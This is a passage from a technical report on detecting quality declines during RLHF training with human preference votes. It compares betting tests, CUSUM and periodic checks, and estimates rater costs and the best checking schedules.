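3. A loss multiplies the wealth by 1 + b, a win multiplies it by 1 − b, and a tie leaves it unchanged.
4. The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false alarm rate.

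The null hypothesis is that no checkpoint is worse than the reference. If q is the probability that the current checkpoint loses the next vote, the expected multiplier is 1 + b(2q − 1). Under the null hypothesis, q is at most 1/2, so the gambler's wealth can't grow on average. If the gambler stops betting on reaching 20, the expected wealth is at most 1. It is also at least 20 times the chance of reaching 20, so that chance is at most 1/20, no matter how long the betting goes on. This result is Ville's inequality, from 1939.

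The argument still holds if q changes between checkpoints, because the bet remains fair or unfavourable as long as q is at most 1/2. *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) gives the general condition that, if the null hypothesis is true, the bet's expected payoff must be zero or less given everything seen so far. The team can therefore decide during the run when to check, which checkpoint to check and how many votes to collect. It can also ask for more votes because a result looks suspicious, which would invalidate an ordinary test. *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis* uses the same inequality in medicine, where researchers are more likely to run another study if the earlier ones looked promising.

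With b = 0.1, the multipliers are 1.1 and 0.9, the same as in Wald's test for a 5-point drop. The following example shows how small losses add up over five checks of 300 votes:

| Check | Wins out of 300 | Gambler's wealth after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 139 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 137 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 136 | 11 |
| 5 | 136 | 40 |

*Own calculation for invented vote counts.*

An ordinary 5% test on 300 votes signals at 135 wins or fewer, so none of these checks would have given a signal alone. But the gambler's wealth passes 20 during the fifth check, which triggers the alarm. This means that at least one checkpoint since the start was worse than the reference, though not necessarily the latest one.

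The team has to choose the reference before collecting the votes used in the test, because the votes that made a checkpoint look best are biased in its favour. The team can switch to a better reference during the run if it then bets only on votes collected after the switch. An alarm then means that some checkpoint was worse than the reference it was compared with at the time.

### Choosing the bet

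The size of the bet determines which drops the test can detect. If the win rate has fallen by δ, the wealth grows fastest with b = 2δ. For a 5-point drop and b = 0.1, its logarithm grows by 0.0050 per vote on average, so reaching 20 takes log(20)/0.0050, or about 600 votes. With the same bet, the wealth shrinks over time if the drop is smaller than about 2.5 points. This bet is also slow to detect large drops. A fall to a 30% win rate takes about 85 votes with b = 0.1 and about 36 with b = 0.4 (own calculations).

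One solution is to divide the initial wealth among several gamblers with different bets and use their total. Khosravi and Huo use five bets, from 0.03 to 0.5. For a 5-point drop, dividing the wealth this way raises the average number of votes needed from about 600 to at most 960 (own calculation), but it makes the test useful for a much wider range of drops. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues instead set each bet from the win rate in earlier votes.

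A bigger weakness is the wealth a gambler loses while the model is doing well. If the checkpoints win 50% of the first 3,000 votes, a gambler with b = 0.1 is left with less than a millionth of the initial wealth. If the win rate then falls to 45%, the gambler's wealth takes about 3,600 more votes to reach 20. It takes even more votes if the early checkpoints were better than the reference.

To prevent this, a team planning ten checks can split the initial wealth equally among ten gamblers, each of whom starts betting at a different check. Their combined wealth is still a valid e-process. The gambler who starts when the decline begins has to multiply their stake by 200 instead of 20, which takes about 1,060 votes regardless of earlier results (own calculation).

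### What can make the bets unfair

The bets are fair only if no one could tell from earlier votes that the next one is likely to be a loss. Several votes from the same rater can break this condition, because a rater's first 20 votes, for example, may make the next one predictable even when raters as a whole are evenly split. If raters vote one after another, casting 50 votes each, and their win rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the chance of a false alarm in a long run with b = 0.1 rises from 5% to roughly a third (own calculation, assuming a large supply of new raters).

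Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, found similar failures in simulations of benchmark scores. Betting tests that assume independent items gave too many false results when items came from the same conversation. The tests also gave too many on a fixed set of questions where one model was better at some and worse at others, even if the models' averages were equal. To handle dependence, Gao and colleagues propose grouping dependent results into blocks and betting on each block's average.

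In a preference check, each rater's votes could form one block, with a single bet on their average. The blocks are independent if the raters are a random sample of the people whose opinions matter. The team should also draw prompts at random rather than work through a list sorted by topic, because several prompts in a row on the newer model's weakest topic could look like a decline.

### Betting tests in model comparison

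Several recent methods use e-processes to rank finished models. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies them to human preferences that arrive over time. Its method concentrates votes on models that are hard to tell apart and can stop early without losing its error guarantee. According to Khosravi and Huo, the method divides the error rate equally among all ordered pairs of models. Ten models form 90 such pairs, so the wealth for each pair has to reach 1,800 instead of 20, which takes about 2.5 times as many votes (own calculation). A stopping test with a single reference tests only one hypothesis, so it can keep the threshold of 20.

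Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assign two gamblers to each pair of models, one betting on each model. They declare a model the winner when the wealth of the gambler betting on it reaches 1/α. A sorting algorithm uses the results to choose the next pair to compare. On three preference datasets, their best methods used 7% to 22% of the available votes and produced rankings that agreed with the data almost as well as rankings based on all the votes.

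A single check can't be expected to save this much, because much of the reduction comes from sorting the models. One of the datasets had 46 models, or 1,035 possible pairs, and merge sort needs at most 213 comparisons to sort 46 items. If every pair had equally many votes, comparing only 213 pairs would cut the votes needed to about 21% of the total. The method used 9.7%, so stopping comparisons early, choosing prompts and adjusting the error rates together roughly halved the remaining votes (own calculation).

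Stopping early also requires enough votes. On the dataset with fewer than 100 votes per pair, the method that used a language model to choose prompts picked the right winner 86% of the time. The error guarantee covers wrong declarations at the threshold of 20, which a gambler with 100 votes can expect to reach only if the margin is at least about 12 points (own calculation).

Kuang and Xia ask whether a new checkpoint ranks among the top K models, which is closer to a stopping decision. Answering only this took 35% to 54% fewer questions on average than Khosravi and Huo's method, but the data were benchmark scores, so the saving may differ for human votes.

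In Kotawala's simulations, based on two pairs of models, a betting test that can be stopped at any time used on average 1.84 to 2.32 times as many questions as a fixed-size test with 80% power. The betting test averaged over 98 possible bets because the true difference was unknown. Its false alarm rates were 3.5% and 4.3%, within the 5% limit.

Some of the extra questions that the betting test needs go toward higher power. The test found the difference in 97% to 100% of the simulations, and a fixed-size test would need 1.88 times as many questions for 97% power as for 80% (own calculation). If a team wants high power anyway, the betting test therefore adds fewer questions than it first appears to.

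Kotawala also applies a planning factor of 2.15 to a benchmark of 12,032 questions, which adds one pair of models to those the benchmark is too small to separate. Kotawala says that the data for this pair don't cross the betting threshold of 20. However, only the first model was right on 1,680 questions, and only the second was right on 1,454. By the study's formula, these counts give a wealth of about 80, well above the threshold (own calculation). The planning factor is useful for deciding how much data to collect, but it can't replace the test.

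### The CUSUM change detector

Factories have a similar problem when a machine works well for an unknown time and then starts to produce defects. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed the test now called CUSUM (cumulative sum) to detect this kind of change. It adds up the logarithms of the multipliers in Wald's test and resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative.

To detect a fall in the win rate from 50% to 45%, the sum S starts at 0 and changes after each vote:

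- After a loss, S increases by log(1.1) = 0.095.
- After a win, S decreases by 0.105, or to 0 if that would make it negative.

The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold h. While the model is at least as good as the reference, S keeps returning to zero, so a long good period doesn't delay the alarm the way it does with a single gambler. The last time S was at zero is also an estimate of when the decline began, which helps in choosing a checkpoint to return to.

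In betting terms, the team tops up the gambler's wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Ville's inequality no longer applies because the top-ups add money the gambler didn't win. A false alarm is certain if the run continues long enough, so the team controls the average time until one occurs. The tradeoff is the detection delay, the average number of votes between the start of the decline and the alarm.

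| Threshold h | Average votes until a false alarm | Detection delay for a 5-point drop | Chance of a false alarm in 6,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,700 | 430 votes | 81% |
| 4 | 11,000 | 630 votes | 42% |
| 5 | 32,000 | 820 votes | 17% |
| 6 | 88,000 | 1,020 votes | 7% |

*Own calculation from a standard approximation, for independent votes. The delay assumes that S is at zero when the decline begins.*

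Raising the threshold by 1 roughly triples the average time until a false alarm and adds about 200 votes to the delay. As with the gambler who stakes 10%, S tends to rise only when the drop exceeds about 2.5 points. The delay in the table therefore understates the time since the peak if quality declines gradually.

### Which test to use

The best test depends on when the decline begins and how many votes the team can collect at once. The next table compares the tests in a run with ten checks of 600 votes each.

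| Test | Chance of a false alarm in the run | Votes to detect a drop present from the start | Votes to detect a drop that begins after 3,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks at 5% each | 40% | 760 | 760 |
| Separate checks at 0.51% each | 5% | 1,330 | 1,330 |
| One gambler | at most 5% | 600 | 3,600 |
| Ten gamblers, one starting at each check | at most 5% | 1,060 | 1,060 |
| CUSUM with h = 6.3 | 5% | 1,080 | 980 |

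*Own calculation, rounded averages for a lasting 5-point drop. Before the drop, the win rate is 50%. Some of these averages run past the end of the ten checks.*

One gambler is the best choice if the decline begins soon after the reference checkpoint. After a long good period, CUSUM is much better than one gambler but only slightly better than ten gamblers who start at different times. CUSUM's advantage grows when the run has no planned end, because a team using e-processes then has to divide the initial wealth among an unlimited number of gamblers, giving later ones smaller shares. If gambler k gets a share of 1/(k(k + 1)), detecting a 5-point drop that begins at the fiftieth check takes about 2,160 votes (own calculation). With CUSUM, the delay stays the same throughout the run, but the team has to accept an occasional false alarm.

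Wald's test is a strong alternative when raters are available on demand. If the team restarts the test at each check and limits the total false alarm rate across ten checks to 5%, detecting a 5-point drop takes about 930 votes on average. This is close to CUSUM's total, but the team collects most of the votes on the first one or two checkpoints after the decline. It also needs only about 310 votes for each unharmed checkpoint instead of 600 (own calculation). A pooled test makes more sense when each check has a small, fixed number of votes, because no single check would be reliable on its own.

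False alarms also matter less if an alarm leads to more votes instead of an immediate return to an earlier checkpoint. A team could use CUSUM with h = 4 and follow each alarm with a fresh 618-vote check at the 5% level. If the model stays exactly as good as the reference for 6,000 votes, there is less than a 3% chance that a second check confirms a false alarm. The second checks add about 330 votes to such a run on average (own calculation). In a run with a real 5-point drop, the first alarm comes after about 630 votes, and the second check confirms it 80% of the time.

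## What does one check cost?

A check of n votes costs F + c × n. The fixed cost, F, covers sampling the answers, quality control and staff time. The price of one vote, c, depends on reading time, hourly pay and platform fees. The fixed cost can exceed the total cost of the votes for short chat answers, but votes make up almost all of the cost for long expert tasks.

### Minutes per vote

The best recent timing for comparing short chat answers comes from *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026). Professional annotators read conversations of three to five turns and chose one of two replies, or neither. They took 56 to 57 seconds on average, after the researchers removed pauses of more than 30 seconds. The median was about 10 seconds lower, but total cost depends on the mean. The conversations came from the dataset that Bai and colleagues released in 2022, and current models probably write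 longer answers.

Long answers take much longer to check. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators took about 7 minutes to compare two long answers to a difficult question about a source document. On *GDPval*, a professional's first review of a model's work took 109 minutes.

Expert comparisons can also be quick. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers compared pieces of legal work, and the median comparison took 1.92 minutes. Comparisons for a stop check would probably take longer. Each lawyer compared all three possible pairs of three documents, so a typical comparison involved only one new document instead of two. Longer documents also tended to win, and the researchers suggest that lawyers may have saved time by favouring length. Votes made that way are unlikely to detect that a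 model has learned to pad its answers.

Asking for reasons adds a lot of time per comparison when the reading is short. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), raters could judge about 90 pairs of code samples an hour, but only 6 when they had to explain their choices. For the 7-minute comparisons, marking good and bad passages added only 9%. Only the votes are needed to test for a drop, so a team could ask for reasons on a small share of the pairs.

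### Hourly pay

The crowdwork platform Prolific recommends paying participants at least $12 an hour and charges companies a fee of 42.857% on top, according to its *What is your pricing?*. Researchers often pay more than the minimum. Participants earned an average of $18 an hour in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026), and about $25 in *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026), which required full-time workers from particular occupations.

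Specialists cost several times as much. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, puts average US pay for AI trainers at $31 an hour in early 2026 (*AI Trainer Salary*). Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor gives $86 as the average for its own contractors, with listings from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Sacra, a research firm, puts contractors' share of Mercor's gross revenue at 60% to 70%, which implies that customers pay roughly $123 to $143 an hour for an expert who receives $86.

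### The price of 155, 618 and 3,860 votes

These are the numbers of decisive votes needed to detect drops of 10, 5 and 2 points.

| Task | Price per decisive vote | 155 votes | 618 votes | 3,860 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answers, crowd raters | $0.68 | $106 | $423 | $2,640 |
| Long answers with a source document, AI trainers | $9.33 | $1,450 | $5,770 | $36,000 |
| Long professional tasks, experts | $343 | $53,200 | $212,000 | $1,330,000 |

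*Own calculation, votes only. Crowd raters take 57 seconds at $18 an hour plus Prolific's company fee. AI trainers take 419 seconds at $31 an hour and experts 109 minutes at $86 an hour, and both receive 65% of what the customer pays. All rows assume 30% ties. The first two also assume that the team pays for 15% of verdicts it later discards.*

The expert row is the least certain. Its cost depends far more on how long each comparison takes than on the expert's hourly rate. *GDPval* puts the full cost of a review at $86, using median wages for each occupation, and notes that this probably understates the market cost of such experienced people. At that price, 618 decisive votes would cost about $76,000. Its graders also wrote detailed justifications, which a stop check could omit. The same number of decisive votes would cost only about $3,500 for legal work at 1.92 minutes per comparison and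 $125 an hour, the rate Yang, Chen and colleagues used for most of their lawyers' time (own calculations).

Discarded votes can raise the crowd price substantially. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* lost about 15% of its judgments to quality control, the share assumed in the table. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), an annotation study, paid all its crowdworkers but kept only some of their work, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. At that rate of loss, a short-chat vote would cost $1.32 instead of $0.68 (own calculation). Catching careless raters early helps, because Prolific doesn't charge for participants who withdraw before finishing.

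### The fixed part

Sampling the answers is cheap. To get 618 decisive votes on short chats, a team needs about 1,040 verdicts and so 2,080 answers. That is about 0.2% of the million answers generated in the final training run by Stiennon and colleagues. Even for *GDPval*'s long tasks, the benchmark's cost ratios imply that GPT-5's work cost about 76 cents per task (own calculations).

Preparing raters adds to the cost. Stiennon's labelers completed paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and the researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Afterwards, 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool used to monitor quality. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* used a lighter procedure for crowdworkers. Each judged eight practice pairs with obvious answers and later saw five pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time. The researchers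 removed anyone who missed more than one practice pair or contradicted themselves on more than two of the five repeats.

The repeat test is risky for a stop check because honest raters also contradict themselves when answers are close. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their verdict 68% of the time after three days. At that rate, the test would remove 19% of honest raters (own calculation). Raters would probably be more consistent within one session, but practice pairs with an obvious answer are still a safer filter.

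Training also affects how many votes each rater should cast. More votes per rater spread the cost of training, but they also increase the design effect. If training takes as long as t votes, and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same rater, the cheapest number of votes per rater is

m = √(t(1 − ρ)/ρ)

If training takes 15 minutes and each vote takes 57 seconds, the most efficient number of votes per rater is about 40 for ρ = 0.01 and 20 for ρ = 0.04 (own calculation). Raters who stay for the whole run need training only once, so they can cast fewer votes in each check.

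At 40 votes per rater, training adds about 40% to the price of short-chat votes. If staff also spend four hours on each check at $125 an hour, the totals are about $650, $1,090 and $4,180 for the three sizes (own calculation). The 618-vote check costs less than twice as much as the 155-vote check and detects a drop half as large. In an expert check, an hour of training for every ten reviews adds only about 5%.

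### How long the votes take

Crowd votes can arrive within a day. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* recruited 420 people on Prolific on September 21, 2026, and another 420 three days later. A short-chat check with 618 decisive votes needs only about 26 people for an hour each. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) is a closer comparison for the largest check. Its crowdworkers finished each study, apparently about 6,000 short judgments (own calculation from the study's costs), within two days. Student annotators, who worked for course credit, took several weeks.

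Long expert tasks are much slower. Getting 618 decisive votes at 109 minutes per review takes about 1,600 hours of work. Forty experts working 20 hours a week would need two weeks (own calculation), plus the time it takes to recruit them.

### Compared with the cost of training

Training Stiennon's 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, and its comparison data took thousands of labeler hours. At an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, the compute would cost about $19,000. Assuming 3,000 labeler hours, the labels would cost about $77,000 at the crowd rate used above. Voting in a 618-vote short-chat check takes about 16 hours, or roughly half a percent of those hours. But ten such checks would cost about $10,900, more than half the price of the compute (own calculations).

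A larger run, on 1,000 GPUs for two weeks, would cost $840,000 at the same price. Ten short-chat checks would add only 1.3% to that, but ten expert checks would cost over $2 million, more than twice as much as the run.

Training compute used while waiting for the result can also cost more than the check itself. If Stiennon's run had used 32 GPUs, a day of training would cost about $1,900, nearly twice the price of the 618-vote check. On 1,000 GPUs, a day would cost $60,000 (own calculations). A team with a large run should therefore be willing to pay raters more for a faster result.

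### Pause or continue?

The team can pause the run until the votes arrive, or let it continue and go back to an earlier checkpoint if necessary. Let C be the cost of a day's compute, W the wait in days and q the chance that the team goes back because of the votes. Pausing costs sCW, where s is the share of the GPUs' value that the team loses during the pause. This share is 1 if the GPUs stand idle and close to 0 if another job can use them immediately. Continuing costs qCW on average, because the team discards the extra training only if it goes back, so continuing is cheaper if q is less than s.

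Suppose the team has a 10% chance of going back, and other jobs can recover half the value of the idle GPUs during a pause. On the 1,000-GPU run, pausing for a day costs $30,000, while continuing wastes $6,000 on average (own calculation). Pausing also always delays the run, while continuing delays it only if the team goes back.

If the team keeps training while it waits for the votes, a late answer wastes compute but doesn't lose the better model, as long as the team has saved it. Releasing an earlier checkpoint requires only its weights, but resuming training from it also requires the optimizer's state and any other networks in training. For a setup like Stiennon's, with a second network of the same size that estimates future reward, a full checkpoint takes about 160 GB. Storing twenty of them would cost about $64 a month at an assumed $0.02 per GB (own calculation), so there is little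 reason to delete checkpoints before the votes are in.

A team can't use a two-week expert check to decide when to stop a two-week training run. The run will be over by the time the votes arrive, so the team can only use them to choose among saved checkpoints.

### When going back is no longer cheap

Once later work depends on a checkpoint, replacing it costs more than the discarded training. A team that has started another training stage from the checkpoint, such as safety training, has to repeat that stage. Smaller models trained to imitate the checkpoint may have inherited its faults. Human comparisons collected on its answers remain valid, but they cover answers that the replacement may rarely give.

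Withdrawing a worse model after release can't undo the harm to people who have already used it, and can cause new problems for customers who have built products around its behaviour. The team should wait for the votes before releasing the model or starting an expensive later stage, even if it lets the run continue during ordinary checks.

Suppose the next stage costs $500,000 and there is a 20% chance that the team will reject the checkpoint based on the votes. Starting the stage before the votes are in wastes an average of $100,000, while leaving 1,000 GPUs idle for a day costs $60,000 (own calculation). Pausing is therefore cheaper, even if the team has no other use for the GPUs.

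### What each error costs

A false alarm can make a team discard good training and miss further improvement. The loss of quality is largest early in a run. In the earlier example, where the best checkpoint beats the starting model 75% of the time, a run that ends halfway to its best distance loses 15% of the possible gain, and its final model would win about 46% of votes against the best checkpoint. But false alarms are rare that early. If the reference is at 40% of the best distance and the current checkpoint at 50%, a 618-vote check gives a false alarm only about 0.3% of the time (own calculation).

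False alarms are most likely on a plateau, where there is little improvement left to lose, so their main cost is compute. A false alarm on the 1,000-GPU run costs $180,000 if the team returns to a reference from three days earlier and repeats the training. A second short-chat check costs about $1,100, so it is well worth running one to confirm the alarm before going back.

A missed mid-run drop wastes compute until a later check catches it. If checks happen daily and a 5-point drop persists, a test with 618 votes and 80% power misses it 0.25 times on average before catching it, which wastes $15,000 of compute on the larger run. With 100 votes and 24% power, the average waste is about $190,000. The larger test costs only about $500 more per check (own calculation). In a real run the drop would probably grow, so later checks would catch it sooner than this calculation assumes.

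At the last check before a release, missing a drop means shipping the worse model. How much harm that does depends on how many people use the model and what they use it for.

If π is the chance of a real drop, the average cost of errors from one check is

(1 − π) × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm + π × (1 − power) × cost of a missed drop

Suppose π is 20%, a false alarm costs $180,000 and a missed drop costs $60,000 for one more day of compute. With a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, false alarms cost $7,200 on average and missed drops $2,400. If a missed drop instead means releasing a worse model, at a cost of $1 million, missed drops cost $40,000 on average. Raising the power to 95% takes about 1,080 votes and lowers that average to $10,000, for about $440 more in short-chat votes and training (own calculations). The usual 5% and 80% are therefore reasonable for a check during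 a run, but the last check before a release should have more power.

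## Should a budget buy more checks or more votes per check?

Suppose a team can afford 3,000 decisive votes over a training run. It wants to catch a lasting 5-point drop and accepts a 5% chance of any false alarm during the run. It could use all the votes in one large check at the end or divide them among several smaller checks along the way.

### Dividing 3,000 votes

If each check uses only its own votes, dividing the votes among more checks reduces power because each check has fewer votes and needs a stricter threshold to keep the total false alarm rate at 5%.

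| Schedule | False alarm rate per check | Power of each check | Votes to detect the drop, each check judged alone | Votes to detect the drop, pooled test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 checks of 100 | 0.17% | 3% | 3,700 | 950 |
| 10 checks of 300 | 0.51% | 20% | 1,490 | 960 |
| 5 checks of 600 | 1.0% | 55% | 1,090 | 1,010 |
| 3 checks of 1,000 | 1.7% | 85% | 1,180 | 1,180 |
| 1 check of 3,000 | 5% | over 99.9% | 3,000 | 3,000 |

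*Own calculation, rounded averages for independent votes, counted from the first check after the drop begins. The 3,700 exceeds the budget, so that schedule would usually miss the drop.*

If the drop begins halfway through the run, ten separate checks detect it before the end 68% of the time, and three detect it 98% of the time. The single check is almost certain to detect it, but only after the run has used all its compute.

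The last column gives the results for CUSUM, which carries evidence over from one check to the next. With CUSUM, thirty tiny checks need about as many votes as five larger ones.

The delay of a pooled test is therefore best measured in votes. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a 2021 survey of the field, makes this point for any stream of data, noting that a delay of 60 samples is two months at one sample a day and one second at 60 samples a second. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) used a form of CUSUM to watch for declining accuracy in medical risk models and found that batching the data had a negligible effect on the delay. They advise keeping batches small enough that a change is unlikely to happen in the middle of one. A preference check meets that condition because all its votes concern the same checkpoint.

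### From votes to training time

What the team pays for is the training that happens between the start of the drop and the alarm. Ho (2023), in *Shewhart control chart*, a set of lecture slides on factory monitoring, gives a simple formula for this time. If T is the time between checks, the average delay is

T/power − T/2

On average, a drop begins midway between two checks, so the next check comes T/2 later. Each check that misses the drop adds another T, and it takes 1/power checks on average to get a signal.

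For the pooled test, the same reasoning gives the number of votes needed minus half the votes in one check. The next table shows this as a share of the run and adds the case of a sudden collapse, in which the win rate falls to 30%. Prices assume $500 of staff time per check and 95 cents per vote, including rater training, as in the earlier short-chat example.

| Schedule, pooled test | Share of the run before the alarm, 5-point drop | Share of the run before the alarm, collapse | Price |
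|---|---|---|---|
| 30 checks of 100 | 30% | 5% | $17,900 |
| 10 checks of 300 | 27% | 5% | $7,900 |
| 5 checks of 600 | 24% | 10% | $5,400 |
| 3 checks of 1,000 | 23% | 17% | $4,400 |
| 1 check of 3,000 | 50% | 50% | $3,400 |

*Own calculation. The test is set up to detect a 5-point drop.*

For the 5-point drop, three to ten checks do about equally well. More frequent checks mainly help detect a collapse, and going beyond about ten adds no further benefit. Thirty checks detect neither kind of decline sooner than ten, and staff time makes them cost more than twice as much. At these prices, I would choose five checks of 600 votes each and pool the results.

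Reynolds and Stoumbos (2004), in *Control Charts and the Efficient Allocation of Sampling Resources*, studied the same choice for factories with a fixed number of measurements per hour. They found that larger, less frequent samples work best when each sample is judged alone. For CUSUM and similar tests, they recommend single measurements taken as often as possible. Tiny checks do less well in the table, partly because it covers only two sizes of drop, whereas Reynolds and Stoumbos also considered temporary changes and slow drifts. Their comparison also leaves out the fixed cost of taking a sample, which can be most of the total cost of collecting human votes.

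The time it takes to collect votes also limits how often checks are useful. If results take a day and the team starts a check every six hours, it will have started four more by the time the first result arrives. Those checks still add evidence, but the team can't use the first result to decide whether to run them.

### How factories choose an inspection interval

Research on this problem in manufacturing dates to the 1950s. To catch a failing machine, inspectors periodically sample n items and plot the result on a control chart, which signals a problem when the result falls outside a limit. Duncan (1956), in *The Economic Design of X-Charts Used to Maintain Current Control of a Process*, showed how to choose the sample size, interval and limit together to roughly maximize average income. According to *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024), this was the first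 cost model for such charts, and Lorenzen and Vance published a unified version in 1986.

For a training run, the sample size is the number of votes per check, and the limit is the alarm threshold. The other quantities are:

- A, the cost of a check
- α, the false alarm rate per check
- Y, the cost of a false alarm
- λ, the chance per day that a drop begins
- C, the cost of a day's compute, which the team wastes if it trains past a drop

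Checks and false alarms cost (A + αY)/T per day. Drops begin at a rate of λ per day, and each wastes C for every day until the alarm. Using Ho's formula for the delay, the total per day is

(A + αY)/T + λC × T(1/power − 1/2)

The first part falls as the interval grows, and the second part rises. The total is lowest when they are equal, which gives the square-root rule:

T ≈ √((A + αY) / (λC(1/power − 1/2)))

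Murthy and Rambabu (1997), in *Design & Application of Economical Process Control Charts*, trace this rule to work by Chiu and use it as the starting point for a more exact search. Because the best interval grows with the square root of the cost of a check, it doubles only when that cost quadruples. An interval half or twice as long as the best one raises the total cost by only 25%, so rough estimates are good enough.

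As a small example, the run by Stiennon and colleagues would take ten days on 32 GPUs at about $1,900 a day. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a drop begins at some point during the run, or about 7% per day, and that a false alarm wastes three days of compute. If each check uses 618 votes, costs $1,090, and has a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the best interval between checks is 3.7 days.

Even at this interval, checks, false alarms and late detection would together cost about $5,300 on average. Without any checks during the run, the team would waste about the same amount on training past the drop (own calculation). For a run this small, the team might as well let it finish and spend the votes on choosing among the saved checkpoints.

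Murthy and Rambabu applied their full method at two iron foundries. At one, a batch of castings went wrong every 30 hours on average, and each hour of undetected trouble cost 361 rupees. The best design sampled 28 castings every 1.33 hours and cost 175 rupees an hour in total, compared with 204 for a more conventional design with 30 castings an hour and a stricter limit. The cheaper design had a power of only about 10% per sample (own calculation from their figures). Low power can be economical when sampling is cheap and the process runs long, but human votes are rarely cheap enough for this.

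Murthy and Rambabu also found that the best design was fairly insensitive to errors in the cost estimates. A higher cost per false alarm lengthened the interval, and more frequent shifts shortened it, as the square-root rule predicts. Deeb and Hryniewicz (2004), in *An approximate optimal economic inspection interval*, list the opposite effect for false alarms, but their formula agrees with Murthy and Rambabu's finding.

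The rule applies to checks judged on their own. *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (2017) tested the Lorenzen–Vance cost formula on charts that carry evidence forward from one check to the next. In all 36 cases, the formula's settings were far from the best ones found by simulation, and using them could add considerable costs. A team that pools votes across checks should simulate its schedule instead of relying on the formula.

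### Where a training run differs from a factory

A factory makes the same product for years, so its managers can estimate how often a machine fails and minimize the average cost over many failures. A training run is short, and the model may get worse once or not at all. Developers have to guess λ from a few earlier runs, which often used a different model or reward model.

*An approximate economically optimal inspection interval* (Deeb and Hryniewicz, 2008) adapts the square-root rule to production runs of limited length. If failures are expensive compared with inspections, its formula multiplies the interval by about √(r/(1 + r)), where r is the expected number of failures per run. The interval is 29% shorter with one expected failure and 5% shorter with ten.

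I don't think developers should apply this correction if they plan to end the run at the first real drop. The formula assumes workers repair the machine and carry on. If training ends at the drop instead, a shorter run reduces the chance of a drop and the expected number of checks by the same factor, so the best interval barely changes (own calculation). The correction makes more sense for a team that goes back and resumes training.

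Pooled tests have a similar problem. In *Optimal Sequential Tests for Monitoring Changes* (2019), a version of CUSUM whose threshold changed over time did better than ordinary CUSUM for a sequence of only 60 observations.

Control-chart models also usually assume a sudden shift that stays the same size. Under the formula of Gao and colleagues, quality falls slowly at first and then faster, so early checks after the peak have little chance of detecting anything. Suppose the run reaches its best distance, d*, halfway through and ends at 2 d*, and the best checkpoint beats the starting model 75% of the time. With checks judged alone against the best checkpoint, the run stops on average at:

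- 1.85 d* with ten checks of 300 votes
- 1.83 d* with five checks of 600
- 1.93 d* with three checks of 1,000 (own calculations, with d growing in proportion to training steps)

The way the team divides its votes matters even less here than for a sudden drop.

The standard model assumes that a failure is equally likely at any moment. But overoptimization becomes more likely as the trained model moves further from its starting point, so evenly spaced checks are probably too frequent early on.

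### Stopping after two declines

A simpler approach is to track one evaluation score and stop when it falls at two successive checks. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in *EvalStop*, using a simulated computing cluster where many customers train models. When a job meets the rule, the scheduler ends it, keeps its best checkpoint and gives the GPUs to someone else.

The main experiment simulated 200 jobs on 64 GPUs and repeated this with five random seeds. Eighty percent of the jobs used RLHF. In 60% of the RLHF jobs, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell by 0.10 to 0.30. In the other 40%, the healthy runs, the underlying score kept rising to the end. The simulation added random noise to all the scores and checked each RLHF job every 15% of the run.

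The rule stopped 99.3% of the declining runs (its recall) and 1.5% of the healthy ones (its false positive rate). Of the runs it stopped, 98.3% were declining (its precision). A rule based on a plateau in the training loss stopped 38.3% of the declining runs and 24.7% of the healthy ones.

Checking more often saved more compute:

| Time between checks | Planned compute saved |
|---|---|
| 5% of the run | 24.1% |
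| 15% of the run | 9.9% |
| 30% of the run | 0.7% |

*Figures from Zhang and colleagues.*

In the last row, checks come at 30%, 60% and 90% of the run and the peak comes after 55%, so there is hardly ever time for two declines before the end. Zhang and colleagues don't report precision or recall for the different intervals, so the table doesn't show whether frequent checks also stopped more healthy runs.

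If the simulation's automated scores are read as win rates against a fixed opponent, a standard deviation of 0.05 corresponds to the noise from about 100 votes, and 0.03 to that from about 280. At 0.05, precision fell to 91.3% and recall to 88.9%, while the false positive rate rose to 7.2%. The simulated declines were large, at 10 to 30 percentage points, and declines of 5 points would be much harder to catch with so few votes.

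The rule's main weakness is that it can stop a run whose quality is flat, a case the simulation didn't test. Three independent noisy scores can come in six equally likely orders, one of which is a steady fall, so the rule has a one in six chance of stopping a flat run after three checks. More votes don't lower this chance, because the rule depends only on the order of the scores and not on the size of a decline.

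| Checks on a flat stretch | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 3 | 17% |
| 6 | 52% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 20 | 97% |

*Own calculation, for independent scores of equal quality.*

In the simulation, healthy runs were protected from false stops because their scores kept rising. Real runs often level off, and a team that checked such a run every 5% of training would almost certainly stop it. Stopping may do little harm if the model would not have improved further, but the team would wrongly conclude that it had become worse.

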